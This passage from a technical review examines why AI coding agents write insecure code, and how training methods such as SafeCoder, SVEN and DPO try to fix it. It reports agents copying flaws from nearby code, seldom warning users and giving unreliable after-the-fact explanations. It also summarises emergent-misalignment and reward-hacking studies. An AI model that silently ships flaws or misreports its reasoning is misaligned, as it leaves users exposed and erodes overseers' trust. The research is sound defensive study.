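| Agents tested | 3 | 5 |
| Attempts per task in each condition | 3 | 5 |
| Average effect of insecure neighbours, compared with none | −3.4 points | Not measured |
| Average effect of secure neighbours, compared with none | +4.4 points | Not measured |
| Average gap between secure and insecure neighbours | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |
| Largest gap (GPT-5.6 Sol in both cases) | 12.5 points | 49 points |

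In the C and C++ projects, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in 42% when it was insecure. Even the least affected agent's success rate fell by 25 percentage points.

The 35.4-point average combines the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code. Sun and colleagues could not separate the two because the tasks depend on the surrounding project and have no neutral version. In the web services, the help was slightly larger than the harm.

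They suggest that the effect is larger in C and C++ because the agent has to read the surrounding code to do the task. The gap would probably be smaller across ordinary C programming, because all 20 tasks had similar code elsewhere in the project for the agent to copy. An automated search found such code for only 253 of 804 candidate tasks.

#### One task, two results

One pair of tasks comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The agent had to write code that adds a two-byte file number to the end of a path, which the program stores in an array of fixed size. The project already had a function that did this for another type of card. In simplified form, it looked like this:

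```c
path = parent_path;
if (path.len >= MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)     // only in the secure version
    return ERROR;
path.value[path.len++] = id / 256;
path.value[path.len++] = id % 256;
```

Without the length check, a path that already fills the array makes the program write past its end. GPT-5.6 Sol found this function in both versions of the task and copied its logic. The new code included the check only when the function did. The exploit failed against the code with the check and crashed the program without it.

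The agent copied an existing solution both times, so the successful attempt is no better evidence of security knowledge than the failed one. Benchmarks that use well-maintained projects may overstate models' judgement by counting secure choices that came from the surrounding code.

The copying was also specific, with agents mostly repeating the types of weakness they had seen. Neighbouring web services made little consistent difference when they had only weaknesses that could not occur in the new service. If insecure code simply made agents careless, those neighbours should have done harm as well.

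### What reminders change

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra instructions. One told the agent to follow the project's existing structure and style, a normal request in software development. In C and C++, this instruction widened the gap between results with secure and insecure surrounding code to 39–55 points. In the web services, it doubled the harm to GLM 5.3's results from insecure surrounding code, from 4.5 to 9 points, and also increased the benefit of secure surrounding code.

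Another instruction warned the agent: "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." This narrowed the gap for every agent in C and C++. In web services with insecure neighbours, Claude Opus 5 did as well as it had with no neighbours, GLM 5.3 recovered part of its loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. Agents also gained less from secure neighbours than they did when told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to make agents rely less on all existing code, rather than help them reject only the insecure parts.

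A general reminder to follow security best practices improved results in both secure and insecure surroundings. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every C and C++ attempt with secure surroundings and in 68% of those with insecure ones. With either the warning or the reminder, all five agents still succeeded more often in secure surroundings than in insecure ones, by 11 to 32 percentage points.

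GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement from 42% to 68% after a reminder about security is good evidence that it had knowledge it was not using. The reminder did not name a flaw or a defence, so it could not have taught the agent about array bounds. The 32% of attempts that still failed are harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked the knowledge or may have looked for problems and missed this one.

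Reminders helped much less with the older models that Blain and Noiseux tested. A security instruction lowered the models' rate of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8% and had almost no effect on memory allocation, even though it mentioned integer overflow.

### What agents say about their own flaws

Sun and colleagues also questioned three agents, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about the vulnerable C and C++ code the agents had written. In one copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the agent to review its code for bugs. In another, they asked why it had written the code that way.

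On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of reviews. General warnings and reports of unrelated bugs did not count. But the experiment again included no secure code for comparison, so it cannot show how often the agents would report the same flaw in code that did not have it. Each agent's result is also based on at most 60 programs.

The agents rarely mentioned these flaws unless asked. When its code was vulnerable, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user 11.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 5.9% of the time. The other three agents never did. A user who reads only the agent's closing message will almost always miss the problem.

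When asked to explain their code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code that contained a similar flaw. This figure is not a reliable measure of how many flaws copying caused, because the explanations were given after the fact. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that a model can give a coherent but misleading account of its decision. The agents could have guessed that they had copied the code because the two passages matched, as any reader would, without any memory of their reasons.

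Explanations do carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

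gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 85% would count as a 25% gain, because it would remove a quarter of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, which suggests some self-knowledge. But 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 said it would let a car continue straight because it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. None of these decisions involved code, so the figures may not carry over to coding agents.

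*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical test. It changes one part of the input and checks whether the decision changes, then whether the explanation mentions the part that changed. Sun and colleagues' experiment with secure and insecure neighbouring code did the first half of this test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58 of 100 attempts with insecure surroundings and 9 with secure ones, so changing the nearby code removed about five in six of its failures. This shows, without relying on agents' explanations, that context affects security. Sun and colleagues asked for explanations only in the insecure condition, so they could not check whether the explanations changed along with the code.

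The explanations also cannot show whether an agent noticed the missing check. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents can prioritise a project's conventions over security, but an agent that never noticed the problem would also say that it had followed the existing code. The lack of warnings is inconclusive too, because the agent may have overlooked the flaw or noticed it without reporting it. Finding a flaw in a later review proves only that the agent can find it when it looks.

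### Edit history and stored preferences

Insecure patterns can also reach new code from outside the project's files. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told assistants with memory across conversations to remember that the user preferred a particular insecure method because it made debugging easier. They then requested code in a new conversation without mentioning the preference. Average rates of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language.

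In one example, ChatGPT normally wrote encryption code that used a fresh random value, which makes identical messages look different once encrypted. After it had stored a preference for ECB, a simpler method, it used that instead. ECB encrypts identical blocks of text identically, so an observer can see patterns in the message.

These users had once asked for the insecure method, so they had partly requested the resulting flaws. But a preference meant for a single debugging session can affect security months later. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in only 10.3%. When Chen and colleagues put the same preference in the prompt, both assistants mentioned it more than half the time. These tests show that an assistant can fail to mention something that influenced its code, though they date from mid-2025 and current versions may behave differently.

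Code editors create a similar problem when they suggest a programmer's next change, because they take recent edits into account. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) typed a password or similar secret into four editors and then undid the edit. The editors suggested putting the secret back in 90% of 40 trials. This is convincing evidence that the deleted text caused the suggestions, since the editors are very unlikely to have produced the same secret by chance.

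Lyu and colleagues' result for insecure database queries is less certain. After a programmer had recently written concatenated queries, the editors suggested another insecure query in 55% of trials, with rates for individual editors ranging from 0% to 80%. Each editor had only ten trials, and the researchers did not run the same trials with a clean edit history.

### A working list of failures

These experiments make it possible to distinguish five kinds of failure, each of which needs a different test:

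| Failure | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model does not know the rule or why it matters | It answers questions about the rule wrongly and misses the flaw in a review |
| Knowledge not applied | The model knows the rule but adds no defence | It finds the flaw when asked, or avoids it after a general reminder |
| Wrong detail | The model adds a defence that does not stop the attack | The code contains a relevant check, but the exploit still succeeds |
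| Copied context | The model repeats an insecure pattern from nearby code, recent edits or a stored preference | The flaw disappears when only that source changes |
| Broken function | The code does not do its job | It fails the functional tests, so a failed exploit says little about security |

Broken functionality is therefore the first failure to rule out. The others can overlap. If an agent copies a function without its length check and then finds the flaw when reviewing the code, it has both copied insecure context and failed to apply what it knew. A model can also miss a flaw in review even though it understands that kind of flaw, so missing knowledge is the hardest of the five failures to prove.

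## What can changing the training data fix?

Changing the training data can teach a model a defence it never learned or change what it writes by default. Changing the default probably matters more for recent models, which have learned most common security rules but often don't apply them. The best results so far come from training on small sets of secure examples after pretraining. The evidence for filtering insecure code out of a large corpus is much weaker.

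### Why frequency matters

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Suppose 70% of the database lookups in a corpus use concatenation, 30% use placeholders, and nothing in the preceding code distinguishes them. The model then minimises its training loss by giving concatenation a probability of 70%.

If a scanner removes a fraction r of the vulnerable examples, their share falls from p to

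p′ = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose 70 of every 100 database lookups in the training data build their queries by insecure string concatenation, and the other 30 are secure. Removing the insecure lookups with a scanner that catches 80% of them would leave 14, so the insecure share would fall from 70% to 32%. Getting that share below 10% would require a scanner that catches more than 95% or, if nothing is removed, more than 600 new secure examples for every 100 original lookups.

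Real models learn from how often code appears in their training data, but they also generalise from related code. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether exposure to a particular piece of code affects a model's preference.

### Testing the effect of exposure

Al-Kaswan and colleagues checked whether the bugs and fixes in their study of Java code had been in the models' training data. The check requires public training data, so they used StarCoder2, Mellum and SmolLM3, which were all trained on The Stack v2, a 68-terabyte collection of public code.

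The researchers searched the corpus with a tool called Data Portraits, which takes 50-character samples at regular intervals from every file, ignoring spaces and line breaks. It stores them in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can check whether it probably contains a given string. This one gives a false positive about 0.1% of the time. Any passage of at least 99 characters from the corpus must contain one complete sample, so the researchers padded shorter statements to 99 characters with the code around them.

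They then sorted the pairs by which version the search had found:

| Found in the training data | Pairs | Fix has lower perplexity, StarCoder2-7B | Fix has lower perplexity, SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 2,335 (14%) | 62% | 54% |
| Neither | 11,286 (67%) | 57% | 56% |
| Both | 2,169 (13%) | 51% | 49% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 (7%) | 44% | 44% |

Both models usually favoured the version they had trained on when the other was absent. Measured by geometric mean probability, Mellum favoured the fix in 64% of pairs when only the fix was in the training data and in 47% when only the bug was. Its published perplexity figures suggest the opposite, but they are probably a copying error. They exactly match its figures for the "both" and "neither" groups, and they contradict the geometric mean probability, which is the inverse of perplexity.

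The models also reproduced bugs most often when their training data contained only the buggy version. Having the fix in the data raised the rate of correct completions only slightly. If this holds for security flaws, removing insecure examples may do more than adding a single copy of each secure one.

However, exact copies cannot explain most of the problem. The models reproduced bugs more often than fixes even when neither version was in the corpus, presumably because they had learned similar mistakes elsewhere. Even when only the fix was in the corpus, Mellum favoured the bug in 18 of 23 pairs where the error was in a unary operator, such as a missing `!`.

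The study is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. Bugs in the "only the bug" group had survived an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 6,169 across all pairs, so they may have looked more natural from the start. The search can also put pairs in the wrong group, since a match may cover only about half of a short statement and miss the part that the fix changed. One measure, the probability of the least likely token, did not shift toward the version in the data.

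The study does point to one improvement that would take little work. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite a finding by Jahanshahi and Mockus that about 17% of files in The Stack v2 have a newer version, and that about 17% of those newer versions are bug fixes. Roughly 3% of the files are therefore missing a bug fix that already exists. The makers of a corpus could replace these files without judging any code themselves.

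### Filtering vulnerable code

Surveys often recommend filtering insecure code out of the training data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), for example, lists removing known vulnerabilities and dangerous patterns among its measures for safer pretraining. Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested filtering on a small scale in *Taught by the Flawed*. They ran Bandit, a security linter, on 113,811 Python functions from public repositories, and it flagged 6,965 (about 6%). They then trained one copy of CodeT5, a small model from 2021, on the full set and another on only the functions that Bandit did not flag.

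They gave both models five short descriptions of risky tasks. The results were:

| Task | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered code |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Does not work | Does not work |
| Look up a user in a database | Injectable query | Query with placeholders |
| Run a shell command | Does not work | Does not work |
| Evaluate an expression | Does not work | Does not work |
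| Load data from a file | Secure | Secure |

The abstract reports that filtering produced "fewer security issues", but the difference was a single query. That query was not valid code, because it repeated `username = ?` many times and lacked quotation marks. Xia and Alalfi submitted every prompt three times and got identical answers, so the repeated runs add no evidence. They acknowledge that their results only weakly support filtering.

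The experiment also did not filter pretraining data. Both copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the filtered model had already learned from unfiltered code. A convincing test would pretrain two identical models from scratch, one on filtered code and one on a random sample of the same size, and run exploits against the code each model writes.

### Mining and synthesising secure examples

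Adding good examples requires far less data than cleaning a whole corpus, but someone has to find or write the examples. *SoK* calls the source of the training signal the dominant question for methods that build security into a model's weights.

One source of training examples is the vulnerability fixes in the history of real projects. In 2024, *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* introduced SafeCoder, which automatically collects these fixes from public repositories. The fixes show how developers solve real problems, but they cover vulnerability types unevenly and often depend on code elsewhere in the project. Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *HexaCoder*, counted only 13 examples of out-of-bounds writes in C and C++ in SafeCoder's data. In an earlier study, fine-tuning on vulnerability fixes improved security by only about 6% in C and 5% in C++.

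HexaCoder creates the missing examples with a language model and uses CodeQL to judge them:

1. Older models write programs with particular weaknesses, guided by a few vulnerable examples. CodeQL confirms that each program has the intended flaw.
2. CodeQL's report supplies a description of the flaw and its line number. The researchers add a hint about the usual defence, such as encoding output to prevent cross-site scripting.
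3. GPT-4 receives the program, the report and the hint. It first explains how to fix the flaw and then rewrites the code.
4. CodeQL scans the new version. If it finds nothing, the old and new versions become a vulnerable-fixed pair.

This process produced 1,776 repairs from 2,042 vulnerable programs. It succeeded for 93% of the Python programs but only 69% of those in C and C++. *SoK* later found that models understand the causes of vulnerabilities less well in C and C++.

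In a test on 30 programs for each of five weaknesses, GPT-4 repaired about 43% when it had to find the flaw itself, 63% with CodeQL's report, and 84% with the report and the hint. A dataset built without this help would have missed many of the harder repairs.

Hajipour and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on the secure versions, computing the loss only on the tokens that the repair changed. Many repairs had added an import, but a model that continues an existing file normally cannot go back and add one. When generating code, HexaCoder therefore has the model extend the list of imports before writing the function. The full method produced up to 85% fewer vulnerable programs than the baselines.

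CodeQL was the security test for both the training examples and the final results, so this figure partly measures how well the models learned to pass CodeQL's checks. The pipeline never ran the repaired programs to confirm that they still worked, although the fine-tuned models kept their scores on a separate test of general programming.

Later projects build their training data differently. *Secure-Instruct* starts from descriptions of weaknesses instead of existing programs. It has a language model write an average of 20 vulnerable snippets for each of 78 combinations of weakness and programming language, then repair them. Because so many snippets failed one of the two scans, the project added a second method that generates secure code directly. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to real vulnerabilities and uses a model to construct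 and review the repairs. It also uses prompts that only imply the need for security, which is closer to how programmers usually ask for code.

### Fine-tuning on code that passed a scanner

Even a very small dataset can change a model's defaults. For *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues wrote 54 secure examples in each of four languages and checked them with CodeQL. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 separately for each language. Before and after training, each model completed ten partly written web programs, ten times each.

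The researchers counted the samples with at least one weakness. They also added up severity scores, which rate each type of weakness from 0 to 10. The averages for the four models were:

| Language | Samples with a weakness before | Reduction in such samples | Implied share afterwards | Reduction in total severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 51% | 87% | 7% | 88% |
| Python | 69% | 80% | 14% | 87% |
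| JavaScript | 87% | 51% | 42% | 70% |
| Java | 77% | 41% | 46% | 75% |

Fine-tuning eliminated SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), in which a program turns untrusted data back into objects that may run an attacker's code. It reduced path traversal, where a user's input reaches files outside the permitted folder, by 62% for GPT-4.1 and 87% for Gemini. The main remaining weaknesses were improper input validation (CWE-20), which fell by only 33% for o4-mini, and missing rate limits (CWE-770). In about one in ten combinations of program and language, the fine-tuned models introduced a new type of weakness.

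Some of the remaining weaknesses may be harmless. In the study's published Java example, CodeQL reports CWE-20 on the line `stmt.setString(1, email)`, which passes an email address to a parameterised query. In a JavaScript example, it also flags a value passed to a placeholder. These programs could check the input more strictly, but they already use the correct defence against SQL injection. CWE-20 made up over 40% of the original findings in both languages, which probably helps explain why Java and JavaScript improved least.

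A more serious problem is that the training examples were secure completions of the same ten programs used in the test. In effect, the models were trained on several correct answers to each question. To check whether the gains extended to other programs, the researchers tried three new ones with weaknesses covered in training. For GPT-4.1, severity fell by 83% on the new Python programs, compared with 74% on the corresponding old ones. For DeepSeek in Java, it fell by 61%, compared with 79%. The models had therefore learned more than the exact answers, but this check did not include kinds of weakness that were absent from training.

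The study also suggests that much of the gain came from changing the models' default behavior rather than adding knowledge. In another condition, each model wrote its own security instructions and then followed them. For the same four models, this reduced severity by 59% on average, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 produced 77% fewer vulnerable Python samples with either method. Since it wrote the instructions itself, it must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed.

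### What makes an example useful

An example teaches everything it contains, including any mistakes in the repair. A good one keeps the original function, uses the library's standard secure call and shows the exact defence. One of the ten test programs greets a visitor by name, and an insecure version puts the name straight into the page. This version prevents cross-site scripting:

```python
from markupsafe import escape

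@app.route("/hello/<username>")
def hello(username):
    return f"Hello, {escape(username)}!"
```

The page still greets every visitor, and `escape` converts characters such as `<` into text that a browser will not run. Rejecting every name with punctuation would also stop the attack and might pass a scanner's checks, but it would exclude valid names such as O'Brien.

Repairing a vulnerability can change what the code does, as in one of HexaCoder's repairs. The original C function reads a number and returns twice its value, which can overflow. GPT-4 added a correct check on the number's size, but the new code shuts down the whole program when the check fails. A model trained on many such repairs could learn to end the program whenever input looks wrong, even though returning an error would usually be better.

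Standard library calls also reduce the risk of new flaws. When Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried to make models write safer code, the models sometimes wrote their own regular expressions to check input. Some of these were so inefficient that an attacker could stall the program with a carefully chosen string (CWE-1333).

A nearly correct example of a defence can be worse than no example. In one sample, GPT-4.1 added a random salt to a password and hashed it with SHA-256, which is so fast that an attacker with a stolen database can test huge numbers of guesses, even though the code looks careful. A training set should show a deliberately slow function such as PBKDF2, with suitable settings.

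### Blind spots, coverage and cost

A scanner's mistakes become part of any dataset it selects. CodeQL missed some cases of path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe deserialisation in Go, so Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues wrote their own script to find them. A filter that relied on CodeQL alone would have kept that code as secure. Wrongly removing secure code could be just as harmful. For example, a filter that removed everything CodeQL reports as CWE-20 would delete some parameterised queries.

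A second scanner would catch some of these errors. In the study's comparison of CodeQL with another analyser, Semgrep, the tools' findings had an average overlap of 0.67, where 1 means complete agreement. Code that both tools accept is safer to train on, although both may miss the same flaws.

Training data also covers a narrow range of weaknesses. HexaCoder targets 11 of the more than 400 types in the catalogue, and its data includes 348 repairs for path traversal but only 21 for improper input validation. Scanners are least useful for checking rules specific to one application, and no general dataset can contain those rules.

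Filtering a pretraining corpus helps only if the maker trains a new model on it. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper, especially with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hajipour and colleagues used. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, matrices of rank 16 contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. But a company must repeat the fine-tuning for each new model, and some makers do not permit it. OpenAI still did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 in early November 2026.

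Secure examples also go out of date. In HexaCoder's main illustration of its method, the model learns to import `escape` from Flask, a Python web framework. Flask removed that import in version 3.0, released in 2023, a year before HexaCoder appeared, so the program fails at startup on a current version. Fine-tuning can reinforce outdated usage like this, so datasets need to be updated as the libraries they use change.

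### Effects outside coding

Insecure training data can also affect behaviour unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote vulnerable code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intent mattered more than the code. OpenAI researchers later found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in other areas, and that telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented this.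 Ordinary public code is a much weaker signal than thousands of deceptive answers, so these experiments do not show that accidental flaws in a corpus have the same effect. They are still a reason for developers not to use the vulnerable half of a vulnerable-fixed pair as an example of a good answer.

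## How do contrastive fine-tuning and preference tuning work?

Training can use the vulnerable half of a vulnerable-fixed pair as an example of what the model should not write. Contrastive fine-tuning raises the probability of the secure version and lowers that of the vulnerable one, token by token. Preference tuning compares whole answers and trains the model to favour the secure one more than it did at the start. In their developers' own tests, several of these methods more than halved the share of insecure code. They can also make a model worse at programming, or improve only its ability to pass a scanner's checks.

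### Why secure examples may not be enough

Training on secure examples alone raises the probability of every token in them, and most of those tokens also appear in the vulnerable version. In the dataset behind SafeCoder, one of the methods below, the two versions of a program differ in only about 9% of their tokens. For example, a secure function might have 200 tokens, 18 of which belong to the fix. If training makes each of the other 182 tokens 1% more probable, the function's log-probability rises by about 1.8 nats and the training loss falls. But the vulnerable version contains the same 182 tokens, so its log-probability rises by about as much, and the difference between the two barely changes.

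Training on the other 18 tokens does favour the secure version. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1, so where the two versions diverge, a more probable placeholder leaves less probability for the quotation mark that opens an injectable query. But the change may be too small to affect the output. If the placeholder rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and the quotation mark falls from 0.7 to 0.55, greedy decoding still writes the injectable query every time. More training on secure examples could make the placeholder the more probable token. A loss that uses both versions acts more directly, by penalising whatever probability the vulnerable tokens still have.

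Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, found that ordinary fine-tuning does little to separate secure code from vulnerable code. They trained two copies of each of six models, one on the secure halves of 803 pairs and one on the vulnerable halves. In four of the models, about 96% of the weights that changed moved in the same direction in both copies. In the other two, 86% and 89% did. Both copies presumably learned the task format and the dataset's style, and only a small part of the change concerned security.

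The loss on vulnerable code can contribute much of SafeCoder's improvement. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* tested SafeCoder with and without this loss. Secure examples alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement in StarCoder-1B but less than half in Phi-2.

### SVEN: steering a model with learned prefixes

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, an early method that used both secure and vulnerable versions of code and left the model's weights unchanged. SVEN trains two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. Each prefix is a short sequence of vectors that the model processes before the prompt, and is about 0.1% of the model's size. The numbers in a prefix can take any value, so an algorithm can adjust them gradually, which it cannot do with words. To make a model safer, a developer attaches the secure prefix and discards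 the other. Writing "The following code is secure" in a comment did not make the model safer.

The training loss has three parts. In the formulas below, c is the prefix that matches the training text, ¬c is the opposite prefix, and mₜ is 1 for tokens in the changed code and 0 elsewhere. Every probability also depends on the preceding tokens, which the formulas omit.

L_LM = −Σ mₜ × ln P(xₜ | c)

L_CT = −Σ mₜ × ln [ P(xₜ | c) / (P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | ¬c)) ]

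L_KL = Σ (1 − mₜ) × KL( P(· | c) ‖ P(·) )

L_LM raises the probability of the changed tokens under the matching prefix. L_CT, the contrastive term, contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, if the model gives a secure token a probability of 0.6 under both prefixes. If the token's probability under the vulnerable prefix is only 0.2, the contribution falls to about 0.29. L_KL keeps predictions for the unchanged code close to those of the original model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For their main model, He and Vechev gave the three terms weights of 1, 4 and 1.6.

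In one of SVEN's training pairs, the secure version fixes a cross-site scripting flaw by wrapping a page's content in `markupsafe.escape(...)`. This fix only adds characters, so a character-by-character comparison would leave nothing to mark in the vulnerable version. SVEN therefore marks the whole affected line in the vulnerable version, but only the new characters in the secure one.

He and Vechev checked their training data by hand and kept 803 pairs, covering nine CWEs in Python, C and C++. Training on an unchecked set about 19 times larger gave worse security and worse code. With the secure prefix, 92.3% of programs from the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model were secure, up from 59.1%. In one task, the original model's code often checked that an array index was below 3 but not that it was at least 0. With the prefix, the code almost always checked both.

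The drawback was a lower score on HumanEval, a set of general programming problems. The share solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, a drop of about a sixth, though He and Vechev describe the two scores as closely matched.

### SafeCoder: penalising the vulnerable tokens

SafeCoder moved the contrast between secure and insecure code into the model's weights. It filtered 145 million commits by keyword and size, which left about 150,000 likely security fixes. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of these and confirmed a fix in 1,211. Balancing and cleaning reduced the set to 465 examples, covering 23 CWEs in six languages, and SafeCoder added SVEN's 803 pairs to them. For each new pair, GPT-4 wrote an instruction that described what both versions do without mentioning security, so the model learned to write secure code without being asked.

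In one pair, the instruction asks for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure version sets `bits=2048`, and the vulnerable version sets `bits=1024`, which is too short. Everything else is identical, so the security losses apply only to the number:

L_sec = −Σ mₜ × ln P(secure tokenₜ)

L_vul = −Σ mₜ × ln (1 − P(vulnerable tokenₜ))

L_sec is the ordinary training loss, restricted to the changed tokens. L_vul is an unlikelihood loss, which grows as a vulnerable token becomes more probable. If `1024` is a single token with a probability of 0.7, L_vul is about 1.20. At 0.1, it is about 0.11.

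SafeCoder mixes the security pairs with ordinary instruction data, either 33,000 coding examples or 18,000 conversations. It applies the standard loss to the instruction data. It also repeats examples of rare combinations of CWE and language so that common combinations do not dominate.

SafeCoder's developers tested it on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The share of generated programs that were secure was 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning and 89% to 93% with SafeCoder. The overall loss in general coding ability was small. All six models lost between 0.9 and 2.7 points on HumanEval. On MBPP, another set of general programming problems, four scores barely changed, one fell by 2.7 points and one rose by 5.6.

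SafeCoder works only during instruction tuning, so a company that has already tuned a model would have to return to an earlier version and repeat the tuning, possibly losing later improvements.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Preference tuning can start from a finished model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It builds on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another depends on the difference between their scores. If r(y) is the score, or reward, of an answer y to a given prompt, then

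P(secure beats vulnerable) = σ( r(y_s) − r(y_v) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

An older approach trains a separate model to predict the reward, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability of an answer at the start and π(y) its probability after training, that second stage maximises

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

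A higher β makes it more costly to move away from the starting model. The expression equals β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), where

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match, so the best possible π is π* itself. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β × ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β × ln Z

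Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the trained model π in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y_s) / π₀(y_s) ) − ln( π(y_v) / π₀(y_v) ) ] )

DPO can therefore train directly on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. The formula is easier to read in terms of the gap g = ln π(y_s) − ln π(y_v), which starts at g₀:

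L_DPO = −ln σ( β × (g − g₀) )

The loss depends on how far the gap has moved, not on which version is ahead.

### A falling loss with an unchanged ranking

The NumPy pair discussed earlier illustrates the consequence. DeepSeek-Coder really did put its secure version 4.91 nats behind the vulnerable one, but the training run below is imaginary, with β set to 0.1:

| Stage of training | Gap in nats | Which version is more probable | DPO loss |
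|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4.91 | Vulnerable, by a factor of 136 | 0.693 |
| Halfway to level | −2.46 | Vulnerable, by a factor of 12 | 0.58 |
| Level | 0 | Neither | 0.48 |
| Original gap reversed | +4.91 | Secure, by a factor of 136 | 0.32 |

The loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69, however large the original gap in probability between the secure and insecure versions. A developer who saw it fall from 0.69 to 0.58 might think the model had learned to prefer the secure version, but that version would still be 12 times less probable than the insecure one. Training software often reports an accuracy figure with the same weakness, since it counts a pair as correct as soon as the secure version's probability has risen at all relative to the insecure version's.

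Long fixes make this worse. By the earlier rough estimate, a fix with 71 extra tokens might start 114 nats behind the insecure version. Once it had gained 50 nats, the loss would be below 0.01 and the training signal would be about 1% of its initial strength, but the fix would still be 64 nats behind. The model might write secure code anyway because it chooses one token at a time, so developers have to test the code it generates.

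DPO can also widen the gap between the secure and vulnerable versions while making both less probable. If the secure version's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the vulnerable version's falls by 10, the DPO loss decreases as much as if the secure version had gained 5 nats and the vulnerable one had not changed. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be neither secure nor functional.

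### ProSec: learning from the model's own mistakes

Pairs from public repositories show other people's mistakes, which may not be the ones a particular model makes. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, built pairs from the model's own errors:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds a risky situation to an ordinary programming task, such as a web page that displays what a user typed.
2. The model in training answers several times, and a static analyser picks out the insecure answers.
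3. The same model receives each insecure answer with a description of the flaw and repairs it. The analyser checks the repair.
4. The repaired code becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

The third step requires a model that can repair a flaw once someone points it out, so ProSec suits models that can write a defence but don't do so unprompted.

A model trained only on these pairs might add security code everywhere, including where it breaks the program. ProSec therefore includes a second kind of pair, in which the prompt is the ordinary version of the task, the preferred response is ordinary code and the rejected response is the security-hardened code.

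Instead of DPO, Xu and colleagues mainly used a related loss called SimPO. It compares average log-probabilities per token and does not refer to the starting model:

L_SimPO = −ln σ( β × [ ln π(y_s)/N_s − ln π(y_v)/N_v ] − γ )

Here N_s and N_v are the numbers of tokens in the two versions, and γ is the margin by which the secure version should score higher. With SimPO, a loss below 0.69 does guarantee that the secure version has the higher average probability.

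On tasks in five programming languages, the share of vulnerable code fell from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B and from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini. The models' average scores on a multilingual version of HumanEval rose by about 4 and 2 points. When Xu and colleagues trained the same models on SafeCoder's pairs instead, the vulnerable shares fell only to 40.3% and 44.7%.

### Localised preference optimisation

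Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, combined preference tuning with SafeCoder's focus on the changed tokens. Their method, localised preference optimisation (LPO), uses this loss:

Δ = β × [ Σ m_s × ln P(secure tokens) / N_s − Σ m_v × ln P(vulnerable tokens) / N_v ]

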